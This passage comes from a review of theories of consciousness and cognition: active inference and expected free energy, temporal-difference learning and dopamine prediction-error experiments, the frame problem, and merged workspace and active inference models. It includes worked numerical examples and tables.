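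Free energy can never be lower than the surprise of the observation, where surprise means the quantity $-\ln p(o)$, not a feeling. For the best estimate in the table, free energy equals this lower limit of 3.32, because the approximation is exact in such a simple case.

### Choosing what to do

An animal can reduce prediction errors by changing its guess, as in perception, or by acting to change its input. In a reflex, the muscles move a limb until its actual position matches the predicted one. This extension of predictive processing to action is called active inference.

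Planning is harder because the observations have not happened yet. In active inference, an agent therefore compares possible courses of action, called policies, by their expected free energy:

$$G = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} - \text{novelty}$$

Risk is the gap between the observations a policy would probably bring and the ones the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how unclearly those observations would indicate the state of the world. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about how the world produces its observations. The agent is more likely to choose a policy with a lower $G$.

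Suppose the woman's brother is equally likely to be at either end of the platform. Without her glasses, she cannot tell by looking which end he is at, and the ambiguity is 0.69. With them, she would be right nine times out of ten, and the ambiguity is 0.33. If she has no preference about which end he is at and has nothing new to learn about her eyesight, risk and novelty are zero. The probability of each policy is proportional to $e^{-G}$, so she puts on her glasses with a probability of 59%. If they pinch badly enough to add 1 to the risk, the probability drops to 35%. Information and comfort trade off directly because both have the same units in this theory.

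Policies also include shifts of attention that involve no movement. In active inference, "attention" can therefore also mean choosing which information to sample. *A World Unto Itself* separates this meaning from precision weighting, which is deciding how much to trust the information once it arrives.

### A framework, a process theory and claims about consciousness

Evidence bears very differently on the free energy principle, active inference and prediction-based theories of consciousness, although people often treat them as a single theory.

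The free energy principle is a mathematical framework. A living thing survives only while its temperature, chemistry and other variables stay within certain limits, and Friston showed that one can describe any system that does this as if it were minimising free energy. Rorot calls the principle a tautology, and Vilas, Auksztulewicz and Melloni (2021), in *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, call it non-falsifiable. No single experiment on awareness could refute it, so none can support it much either.

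Active inference is a process theory, and models built with it can be wrong. Thomas Parr and Friston, for example, modelled hemineglect, a condition in which people with damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, are unaware of things on the opposite side. They made a simulated agent completely certain of how things on its left would look. Looking left then offered no novelty, so the agent stopped looking there. The model also implied that healthy people's brain responses grow as they become familiar with a scene, and Whyte and colleagues report that a later study using magnetic recordings found this.

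Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, object that predictive processing has an unrestricted number of adjustable parts and could be made to fit even impossible phenomena. Whyte and colleagues agree that one can nearly always build several models of the same data, some of which will contradict one another. But they reply that almost all of these models treat attention to a stimulus as the precision of the link between the world and the senses, so an attentional effect that did not fit this shared assumption would damage most of the field. This is a fair reply about the shared assumptions, but fitting existing data is still weak evidence for any one model. A prediction made in advance, as in the hemineglect case, is much stronger evidence.

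Active inference needs a further claim to specify which of the brain's beliefs are conscious. A researcher could accept its entire account of precision and policies and still reject every such claim proposed so far. In 2021, Vilas and colleagues judged the claims linking active inference to consciousness still preliminary because they did not identify the mechanisms that would produce consciousness.

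### The winning guess

Hohwy's proposal stays closest to the basic theory. He holds that people consciously perceive whichever guess about the world is currently most probable given the evidence. This adds to prediction a competition among guesses that only one can win.

Hohwy's main example is binocular rivalry. When one eye sees a face and the other a house, the brain has two guesses and cannot combine them, because it strongly expects that two objects do not occupy the same place. If it settles on the face, the input from the other eye remains unexplained. The unexplained error builds up until the brain switches to the house, which leaves the face unexplained, so the two alternate. According to Rorot, Hohwy also requires the winning guess to be precise, which means the person must be attending. This makes his account similar to Prinz's.

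If the winning guess is what people see, predictions from it should travel back to early visual areas. Van Kemenade, Wilbertz and colleagues tested this in *Non-stimulated regions in early visual cortex encode the contents of conscious visual perception* (2021), using brain imaging and a display that people could see in more than one way. They found that parts of early visual cortex that received no direct stimulation carried information about what people were seeing. The result fits Hohwy's account, but Lamme's theory also relies on feedback to early visual areas.

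A brain might settle on many best guesses without the person becoming aware of them. Whyte and colleagues therefore add that a belief becomes conscious when it changes slowly enough, and is precise enough, to guide a choice between alternative actions. Reporting "I saw it" and betting on an answer are choices of this kind. The belief only has to be *able* to guide such a choice, as with Block's "poised" information. The required precision varies with the decision, so a glimpse might be precise enough for someone to say that a face appeared but too imprecise for her to say whose it was.

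A related theory makes action more central. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) propose that conscious content can change only through active inference, whether by moving the eyes or by shifting attention, and they are collecting data to test this. But they count any control of precision that serves a policy as attention. If someone became aware of a stimulus without attending to it in the ordinary sense, the researchers could still say that some other precision control was at work. The theory would be easier to refute if they specified beforehand which kinds of precision control an experiment would remove.

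### Feelings and the body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth applies prediction to interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. In his account, the brain predicts heartbeat, breathing and temperature from noisy signals, just as it predicts a visual scene, and emotions and the basic experience of being a self depend on these predictions.

Predictions about the body serve mainly to regulate it. When someone's temperature falls, her brain usually treats normal temperature as a fixed expectation and makes her shiver until the error disappears, rather than just revising its estimate of her temperature. Alexander Tschantz and colleagues simulated this process. Whyte and colleagues explain that when the expectation was too imprecise compared with the incoming signals, the agent changed its belief about what its temperature should be and failed to correct its actual temperature.

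Whyte and colleagues also describe experiments in which people tapped along with their own heartbeats. During a breath-hold, healthy people gave their heartbeat signals more weight, but patients with depression, anxiety, eating disorders or substance abuse disorders did not. A large preregistered study covering several diagnoses found the same. These results support the idea that the brain adjusts the precision of bodily signals, but they do not show that predicting a bodily signal makes anyone feel it, since much of the body's regulation goes unnoticed.

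The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) that consciousness is most basically feeling, and that feeling is how an organism registers uncertainty about whether it will meet its needs. Breathing normally goes unnoticed because automatic control is enough. If the air runs out, automatic control no longer works, and the person feels an urgent need for air and has to find another response. On his account, feelings get worse as this uncertainty grows and better as it falls. Solms places the basic mechanism in the upper brainstem, citing children born without most of their cortex who still show pleasure and distress.

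A program by Casper Hesp and colleagues, reviewed by Whyte and colleagues, shows how such a signal could be useful. The agent tracks whether new observations make it more or less confident in its plans, and it relies less on planning when its confidence drops. It did better than a version without this signal at a task whose rules changed partway through. The program supports Solms's view that tracking one's own uncertainty is useful, but not his further claim that a creature that does this feels something. If that claim is right, feeling could occur in creatures with little ability to report or reason, so Solms's theory is much more about experience than about awareness-like control.

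### A model of the whole situation

In neurorepresentationalism, the theory of the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, many predictive systems for sight, hearing, touch and the body together build a survey of the person's present situation. A single prediction about a colour or a sound is too small to be an experience. People can use the survey to plan, but habits and reflexes don't need it. The survey usually contains more than any single report, so the theory allows for more experience than people can describe at once. Robinson and colleagues note that the theory accepts that actions shape experience, but also allows experience to change without any choice of action.

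Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, set three conditions for consciousness. First, the system must simulate a world, which determines what it can know or act on. Second, inferences must compete to enter this simulated world, and only those that fit together and reduce long-term uncertainty can enter. The third condition, epistemic depth, is that the system must repeatedly share the resulting beliefs throughout its levels, so that the model of the world comes to include the fact that it exists.

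The beautiful loop account also includes a "hyper-model" that represents and controls the precision settings at every level. Since predictive theorists identify attention with precision, the hyper-model is close to Graziano's attention schema, although it covers the whole system and not just the person's current attention. The repeated sharing also resembles a workspace broadcast, and other researchers have explicitly merged prediction with the workspace. Evidence of widespread sharing would therefore not favour the beautiful loop over workspace theory. Epistemic depth is the distinctive part of the account, so experimenters need a way to measure it separately. *Awareness of being*, a computer model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, offers one possible mechanism for epistemic depth but describes the connection as speculative.

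### Prediction without awareness

All these theories face the objection that the nervous system makes many predictions that people are unaware of. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* cites spinal reflexes, which some researchers explain by prediction, and evidence that people can make near-optimal inferences from stimuli they did not consciously perceive. Classic studies of unconscious learning are weaker evidence than they look because, as *Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* points out, people saw the letters or shapes perfectly well and were unaware only of the pattern in them.

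Marvan and Havlík give a better example in *Is predictive processing a theory of perceptual consciousness?* People with beat deafness, a form of amusia, cannot tell that a beat is missing from a rhythm. Yet their brains typically produce the mismatch negativity, an early response to unexpected sounds that many researchers interpret as a prediction error. In people with amusia for pitch, the brain responds to changes as small as an eighth of a tone. If the mismatch negativity does reflect updating, their brains correct a prediction they never become aware of.

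Marvan and Havlík also argue that awareness does not require updating. The Ames window is a trapezoid painted to look like a rectangular window. It rotates steadily in one direction but appears to swing back and forth, and people go on seeing it swing after they learn how it works. This is a good argument against the claim that people are conscious only of what their brains are updating, but a much weaker one against Hohwy's account, because a very precise expectation can outweigh the sensory evidence. If the woman's prior expectation had a variance of 0.01, an observation of 14 metres would move her estimate only from 10 to 10.04.

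Some predictive theorists reply to the amusia example that only the higher levels of the hierarchy matter for consciousness. Marvan and Havlík answer that people are conscious of colours and textures, which the visual system processes early, and that nobody has specified where the higher levels begin. Friston argues for a different criterion, that a conscious system can represent events that have not happened yet and compare what would follow from different actions. A spinal reflex does neither. Vilas and colleagues note that both abilities come in degrees, so on this view consciousness does too. But the criterion applies more naturally to whole systems than to single beliefs, and a person with beat deafness can plan as well as anyone.

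Whyte and colleagues' condition handles the example best, at least for awareness-like control. The mismatch response occurs, but the listener cannot use the information in it to decide whether to say the rhythm was regular. However, a workspace theorist would say much the same, and this explanation depends on the information being available for choice rather than on prediction.

The missed patches in Koenig and He's experiment are harder for Whyte and colleagues to explain. People who reported seeing nothing still guessed the orientation better than chance, so some information guided their choice. Whyte and colleagues could reply that the information was too imprecise to be conscious. But they set no fixed level of precision, so to test this reply, experimenters would first have to establish how much precision the task requires without relying on what people say they saw.

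## Reward prediction and relevance: what each account computes

In active inference, an agent's preferences are one term in expected free energy. Theories of reward learning start from what an animal wants and explain how its past rewards determine which sights and sounds it acts on. Their central quantity is the reward prediction error, a single number for how much better or worse an outcome was than the animal expected.

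### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought temporal-difference learning into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner gives each state (each situation it can be in) a value, which is the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After every step it calculates a reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

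Here $r$ is the reward received during the step, $V$ is the value of a state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner then multiplies $\delta$ by its learning rate and adds the result to $V(\text{now})$.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, with all values starting at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moments before it stays at zero.

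| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error as the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice omitted after many trials | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

On trial 1 nothing predicts the juice, so the error is 1 and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On trial 2 the light leads to a pause that now has value, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and half of this is added to the light's value. From trial 3 onwards, the light causes a positive error as soon as it comes on. Eventually the pause has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9, and the juice no longer causes an error. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

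### Dopamine and the prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys behave much like $\delta$. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

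The same equation explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

Dopamine neurons respond in much the same way as one another, and *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes their output as a global signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. This resembles a workspace broadcast, but it has almost no content because $\delta$ is only one number.

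To make the model work, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain represents each moment after the light separately, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how it does so. Much of the later dispute is about which states an animal's brain keeps track of.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn in the opposite direction. When a reward arrives, the animal looks back for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. Bayes' rule then turns this backward association into a forecast:

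$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. The backward association is perfect, with a value of 1, because a tone came before every drop. The forecast, which is the chance that a drop will follow a tone, is only 1 × 10/100, or 10%. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to its causes, not that the forecast was wrong. An event is worth tracing if it is rewarding or leads to something that is.

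Both theories can explain blocking and most of the classic recordings, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on which the theories disagree, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one test, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every animal, although the mice licked eagerly from the start and the first drops should have caused the largest prediction errors. In another test, the experimenters lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The response to the tone did not change significantly, although discounting should have weakened it.

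Jeong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, because a theorist is free to choose the states. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used that freedom in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time, then gave extra water between the odour trials. The extra water came without warning for some mice and after a different odour for others. The first odour came before half of all the rewards in both groups, so the backward account predicts the same change for both.

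Unannounced water reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the first odour, while announced water left licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the brain also assigns a value to the time between trials. When free water may come at any moment, that value rises, so the first odour is less of an improvement. In the example above, raising the value of the moments before the light from 0 to 0.3 would cut the error at the light from 0.81 to 0.51. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 settings of the backward model, and none reproduced the pattern. They also showed that their models fit the results of an earlier experiment with two cues and two foods, reported in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*. Those results had seemed to favour the backward account.

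In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, the laboratory behind the backward account later tested what makes animals forget (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught mice that two tones were each followed by sugar water half the time, then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that heard only the unrewarded tone stopped licking but relearned within a few trials once the rewards returned. Mice that continued to get rewards after the second tone during this phase relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it. The backward account predicts this because each reward that arrives without the first tone before it weakens the stored association. It also correctly predicted that such rewards would have this effect more than two days after the mice had stopped responding. A neural network of the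 kind Qian and colleagues had used did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a study from the same laboratory, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice with 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 trials to learn that a tone predicted reward, while mice with 600 seconds needed about nine. The total training time hardly differed. Nothing in standard temporal-difference models explains why the learning rate, set arbitrarily at 0.5 in the table, should grow in proportion to the time between rewards. The table also implies that a dip at a missing reward should appear early. If the juice had not come on trial 3, the error would have been −0.75, when the error at the light was only 0.20. But in mice rewarded on half the trials, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25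 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the model in which animals learn the timing of a reward later than its link to the cue might explain this delay.

The dispute between the two theories is unresolved. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning looks wrong, but a version with richer states explains Qian and colleagues' result better than the rival theory does. An experiment on awareness that relies on "the dopamine prediction error" therefore needs to specify the states and the learning rate.

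How learning leads to action is also uncertain. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* criticises trial-based models for predicting the strength of an association without specifying how it relates to behaviour. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* proposes that brief dopamine responses drive behaviour directly, and reports that licking tracked the dopamine response rather than the cue's value. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* points out that dopamine depletion affects performance more than learning. If so, a cue could lose its influence on an animal's behaviour even though the animal still remembers what the cue means.

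### Other kinds of surprise

A reward prediction error is signed and concerns only how good the outcome was. In predictive processing, sensory prediction errors concern what arrived, regardless of its value. Unsigned surprise is only the size of an error. The table shows how these differ for someone who expects one drop of apple juice.

| What arrives | Reward prediction error | Unsigned reward surprise | Sensory prediction error |
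|---|---|---|---|
| One drop of apple juice | 0 | 0 | None |
| Two drops of apple juice | +1 | 1 | Yes |
| Nothing | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| One drop of cherry juice she likes equally | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Salience, or how conspicuous something is, differs from all three. A flashing sign is salient even when the passenger expects it and it has nothing to do with reward.

Unsigned surprise matters here because some theories use it to explain attention. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* contrasts two of them. In the Pearce-Hall model, animals attend more to a cue when its consequences have recently been surprising, for better or worse:

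$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \eta\,|\delta| + (1-\eta)\,\alpha_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how readily the animal learns about the cue, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\alpha$ changes. In Nicholas Mackintosh's model, animals attend more to cues that predict reward reliably. A light that always leads to juice should therefore lose attention under the first model and gain it under Mackintosh's. A finding that "reward attracts attention" could support either model, unless the experimenter varies the size of the reward separately from its reliability.

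Dopamine reflects more than reward prediction error. Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also respond to novel stimuli, usually for only a few presentations. In rats, activating or silencing these neurons can change what the animals learn about two neutral stimuli that bring no reward. Altering dopamine may therefore change more than an animal's expectations of reward.

### Claims about awareness

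Reward prediction has much weaker links to awareness than broadcasting or attention does. A few lines of code could produce the table of errors for the light and the juice, but the program could not report the light, reason about it, or use it for a new purpose. Learning can also occur without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a book review, cites experiments in which people learned to fear pictures they had not consciously seen.

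Simple temporal-difference learning also lacks the flexibility that defines awareness-like control. Suppose the juice makes the monkey ill away from the laboratory. The light still has a value of 0.9 afterwards, because the learner has stored a number and not the fact that the light leads to juice. The learner would have to go through the whole sequence again, probably several times, before the light's value fell. An animal that knows the light leads to juice could ignore the light at once.

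Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka include this kind of flexibility in their proposal. They argue that unlimited associative learning marks the point in evolution at which animals became conscious. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, connect a cue to a delayed reward, build one association on another, and revise the value of a cue when circumstances change.

*Consciousness*, a recent restatement of the proposal, traces the method to the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti. He listed capacities that most scientists would agree are jointly sufficient for life, then looked for a testable trait that only a system with all of them could have. Ginsburg and Jablonka did the same for minimal consciousness. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, their list includes global broadcast, attention, voluntary goal-directed behaviour,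 and the ability to change what one values.

Unlimited associative learning is therefore evidence that an animal has everything on the list. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes it as a marker of the transition to consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) made the stronger claim that it also drove the evolution of consciousness. Neither claim implies that reward prediction errors are sufficient for awareness. Because the list includes broadcast and attention, finding this kind of learning in an animal would support workspace and attention theories as much as any theory based on reward.

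Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry, in *Consciousness Matters* (2022), reverse the connection by arguing that experiences have value in themselves for the person who has them. This value gives her a common currency for comparing very different things, they argue, such as a warm bath and a conversation. Their claim is about what experience is for, and it is less convincing as an account of control, because $V$ already puts different outcomes on one scale and nobody supposes that the number has to be felt.

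The preprint *A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (Sousa, 2026) comes closest to claiming sufficiency, but its claim concerns dopamine rather than prediction errors. It proposes that dopamine signalling in several brain regions sets how intense experience is. In this model, a region with too little signalling limits that intensity, and the other regions cannot fully compensate. Serotonin affects how complex and significant the experience feels. The model predicts that two states will be equally intense if they match in these dopamine signals, their history and a list of other conditions.

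The evidence for the model is slight. Sousa analysed sleep and movement data from people in a Parkinson's disease study. The main estimate linked medication to how long people took to reach sustained dreaming sleep, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The data included no measure of experience. Even if the model were right, it would explain how vivid experience is overall, but not why a person can report one patch of stripes and not another.

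### The frame problem

In all the animal experiments above, the experimenter had already removed nearly everything that didn't matter, leaving the mouse a tone, an odour or a drop of water to learn about. No one has done this for the woman on the platform. Half an hour ago she walked past a notice that the lift was out of order. It didn't matter when she read it, but it matters now that her brother has stepped off the train with a heavy suitcase. The bus timetable beside the notice and nearly everything else she remembers still don't matter.

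John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. In their version, a program that uses logic to reason about an action needs a description of what the action changes and of the many things it leaves unchanged. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, took up the broader question of how an agent finds what matters without checking everything. If the woman had a million facts in memory and could check one every millisecond, checking them all would take nearly 17 minutes. Some facts matter only in combination, and checking every pair would take about 16 years.

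**Broadcast.** In *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars argue that no central process has to search. The workspace broadcasts information about the suitcase to every specialised process at once, and each checks only whether it has something to contribute. If one check takes a millisecond, a million processes working in parallel could all finish in that time. The process that stores the notice responds, competes with any others that respond, and may enter the workspace.

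This is a good answer to the problem of time. But each process still needs a way to recognise that a suitcase is relevant to the information the process holds, and the competition needs a measure of which response matters most. Shanahan and Baars divide the judgement of relevance into many small judgements, but their theory has yet to explain how the brain makes them.

**Relevance realisation.** In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argue that relevant things share no feature a theory could describe. They compare relevance to biological fitness. Darwin explained how fitness comes about even though no single feature makes all fit animals fit. In their account, relevance emerges as the brain continually adjusts the balance between opposing tendencies, such as exploiting what it knows and exploring,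 or concentrating its effort and spreading it.

The comparison with fitness explains why nobody has found a list of relevant features. However, natural selection has a definite mechanism, in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Relevance realisation needs an equally definite rule for when the balance should shift and by how much. Vervaeke and others have since connected the idea with precision weighting in predictive processing, which supplies a rule but makes the theory harder to distinguish from the predictive accounts.

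In active inference, information is relevant if getting it would lower expected free energy, as putting on her glasses did for the woman on the platform. This definition is precise, but the calculation in that example considered only the two ends of the platform and the glasses because the modeler had left out everything else. The number of possible plans, or policies, also grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans to compare. The agent needs some way to narrow the model and the plans before the formula can help.

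**Learned value and priority maps.** Many attention researchers suppose that the brain keeps a priority map, in which each location has a score that combines how conspicuous it is, how well it matches the person's goals, and how rewarding similar things have been. Attention goes to the location with the highest score. This is fast because most of the computation happened earlier, during learning. Temporal-difference learning could supply the part of the score that depends on reward.

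Jeong and colleagues add that learning might be manageable if an animal looks back from each reward to the cues before it, because rewards are much rarer than cues. An animal that meets one cue a second and six rewards an hour would have to update 3,600 forecasts an hour if it learned forwards, but would need to look back only six times, though each time it would have to consider all the cues it remembered. This approach is weak in new situations. If the woman has never had to carry a suitcase past a broken lift, she has no learned value to make the notice stand out.

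### Is relevance a mechanism of its own?

All four answers describe ways of performing the same function, and they can be combined. A priority map could decide which signals compete for the workspace, and expected free energy could set the scores on the map. *Representation Internal-Manipulation (RIM)* (Baldassarre and Granato, 2019) combines several of these parts. In this theory, consciousness involves taking representations apart, combining them, and making them more abstract or more specific in pursuit of a goal, and the person's motives drive the process that selects what to work on. The theory has no separate component for relevance because motives and selection already perform that function. On present evidence that seems right, and "relevance" is better understood as a name for the function than as a rival mechanism.

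An experimenter could still test the different ways of doing it with a laboratory version of the station. Participants would learn a set of facts, with equal practice, attention and reward for each, and later face a situation where one of them suddenly mattered.

If selection depends on broadcast, people should use the fact that the lift is broken only when they are aware of the situation that makes it relevant, so a masked picture of a suitcase should not bring it to mind. If selection depends on learned value, the fact should have no advantage the first time and gain one as using it is rewarded. If selection depends on expected free energy, it should depend on whether the fact could change a decision. A woman who had already decided to take the stairs should be less likely to think of the broken lift than one who was still choosing, even though lifts are equally related to suitcases for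 both. Relevance realisation makes no separate prediction here until someone specifies how the opposing tendencies should shift.

To show that relevance is a separate mechanism, experimenters would need to find that people select the right fact even when independent measures of attention, learned value, expected information and access to the workspace don't predict that choice. An injury or ablation that removed this ability but left the other four intact would be stronger evidence, because the measures might fail to predict people's choices only because one of them was poor.

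## Where the accounts predict the same result, and how to weigh a test

Models that combine the accounts make them harder to separate. Some of these models reproduce findings that once seemed to favour a single theory. This could mean that the theories describe one process in different words, or that the mathematics is flexible enough to fit any result.

### A workspace inside active inference

*The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace* (Whyte and Smith, 2020) presents the most detailed combination, a program that has the structure of a workspace but perceives and chooses entirely by active inference. The lower of its two levels represents the visual system and infers what is on the screen at each moment. The upper level represents the frontal and parietal network. It works more slowly, infers which sequence of pictures the trial contained, and selects a report such as "I see a square".

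On each trial, an array of bars surrounded by coloured discs changed into a square and back again. The model represented both stimulus strength and attention as precision, meaning how reliably the input indicated a square. Whyte and Smith ran 100 trials in each of four conditions.

| Signal | Attention | Forced choices correct | Square reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Elsewhere | 47% | 10% |
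| Strong | Elsewhere | 58% | 11% |
| Weak | On the square | 61% | 36% |
| Strong | On the square | 96% | 99% |

The pattern resembles the four categories proposed by Dehaene and colleagues, which range from subliminal to conscious. Activity at the upper level was also highest when the model reported the square, and Whyte and Smith interpret this peak as ignition.

This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Whyte and Smith searched for the settings that best reproduced known behaviour and deliberately made the threshold for reporting stricter than the threshold for guessing. As they point out, the search could have failed, so its success supports the model. The support is slight, though, because many models in which strength and attention both add to the evidence would produce a similar table.

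Their second simulation copies an experiment on inattentional blindness by Michael Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, people watched the discs for a change of colour, and half of them never noticed the square. Questions about the square then alerted them to it, and in the second phase everyone saw it, although their task was still to watch the discs. In the third phase, their task was about the square. Workspace theorists had treated a late brain wave called the P3 as a sign that information had entered the workspace. But the P3 appeared only in the third phase, so people in the second phase saw the square without it.

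Whyte and Smith set the signal strength so that the model reported the square on about half of the first-phase trials. They changed only the attention setting between phases, from 0.05 in the first to 0.2 in the second and 1 in the third. Reports rose from 53% to 99% and then 100%, but a large late wave appeared only in the third phase. In the model, a report depends on how confident the upper level is, while the wave depends on how fast that confidence changes. Suppose confidence in the square climbs from 50% to 95% within 100 milliseconds on one trial and within 500 on another. The model reports the square on both trials, but confidence changes five times as fast on the first.

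One mechanism therefore explains both the reports and the missing wave. But this explanation requires dropping the original theory's claim that entry to the workspace is always sudden. In the combined theory, awareness can also build up gradually, so a missing late wave is no longer evidence against that theory.

The model makes predictions about expectation, on which the original workspace theory took no position. If a person attends to a strong stimulus, expecting it should make her more likely to report it and shrink the late wave. Whyte and Smith cite a 2011 experiment by Lucia Melloni and colleagues that found both effects, although it did not vary attention and was published nine years before the model. The model also implies that expectation makes forced choices more accurate, but Whyte and Smith cite a study in which cues made stimuli more visible without improving accuracy. They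 suggest that the conflict might disappear if the lower level made the forced choice. The brain may well work that way, but allowing this option lets the model fit either result.

### Attention and reward in another notation

Active inference rewrites attention as precision and reward as a prior preference. The two translations work differently.

Suppose the input from an attended square is right 90% of the time, and the input from an unattended one 55% of the time. Starting from even odds, one observation raises the viewer's belief to 90% for the attended square or 55% for the unattended one. In log odds, which add across observations, the attended observation contributes $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and the unattended one $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$, so attention has multiplied the evidence by about 11. Whether attention is treated as gain or as precision, the predicted belief is the same after any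 number of observations in tasks like this. The predictions differ when the person already expects something, because precision then acts on the prediction error.

For reward, an active inference agent has a probability distribution $C(o)$ over the observations it prefers. Let $r(o)$ be the reward that comes with observation $o$, and set

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] = \mathbb{E}[r(o)] - \ln Z.$$

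The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every plan. If no plan offers any information, the agent ranks its plans in the same order as an agent that maximises expected reward. An outcome worth 2 units more than another is about 7.4 times as probable in the preferences.

Any rewards can be rewritten as preferences in this way, so the rewriting is no evidence that the brain works with preferences rather than rewards. The theories do differ in that an active inference agent will seek information even when no reward depends on it, but a reward theorist can get similar behaviour by adding a bonus for exploring. The rewriting also covers only choice. $C(o)$ does not explain how an animal learns that a light predicts juice, which is what reward prediction errors are meant to explain. Whyte and Smith say that their model could in principle explain why reward affects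 what people see, but the agent in their simulation had no preference among the reports, so preferences did not affect the result.

### Mergers that change the theories

*An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* (Safron, 2020) combines active inference with workspace theory and integrated information theory. Safron proposes that consciousness may be what it is like to be a system that models itself and the world coherently in space, time and cause. In his theory, highly integrated groups of neurons also function as workspaces.

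The original theories contradict one another, so Safron has to change them. He says that integrated information theory allows a single elementary particle to be minimally conscious, while workspace theory allows a computer program with a shared memory to be. Neither theory requires a body, whereas Safron requires a real or richly simulated one, along with a model of the world. He also places the source of experience towards the back of the cortex and says the frontal areas contribute to access. Even if his theory is right, it shows only that revised versions of the theories are compatible. Someone who believed the original integrated information theory would still disagree with him about whether a highly integrated system that modelled nothing was conscious. Whyte and Smith add that such mergers remain largely conceptual and do not yet produce detailed simulations.

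Rival theories can also use the same mathematics. Like Whyte and Smith's model, Stephen Fleming's higher-order model is a hierarchy that infers the causes of its input. But Fleming's model adds a state for whether anything is present, regardless of what it is. In his model, a person becomes aware of a stimulus when her brain infers "present". Fleming says ignition occurs because a stimulus can be present in many ways and absent in only one, so presence causes a larger change of belief. Whyte and Smith leave this state out. They argue that someone who misses a stimulus doesn't perceive absence, because she still sees the screen.

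Evidence that the brain infers the causes of its input would support both models equally. To choose between them, experimenters would need to look for the extra state, for instance by testing whether a brain signal that distinguishes seen from missed faces also distinguishes heard from missed tones.

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues, much as Miłkowski and Litwin do, that the whole approach grows more elaborate to accommodate results that don't fit it. Moving the forced choice to the lower level would be an example, at least until someone tests a new prediction that follows from the move. The criticism also applies to workspace theory, whose proponents stopped treating the P3 as a marker of access after the results went against it.

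### Study design and the theory it supports

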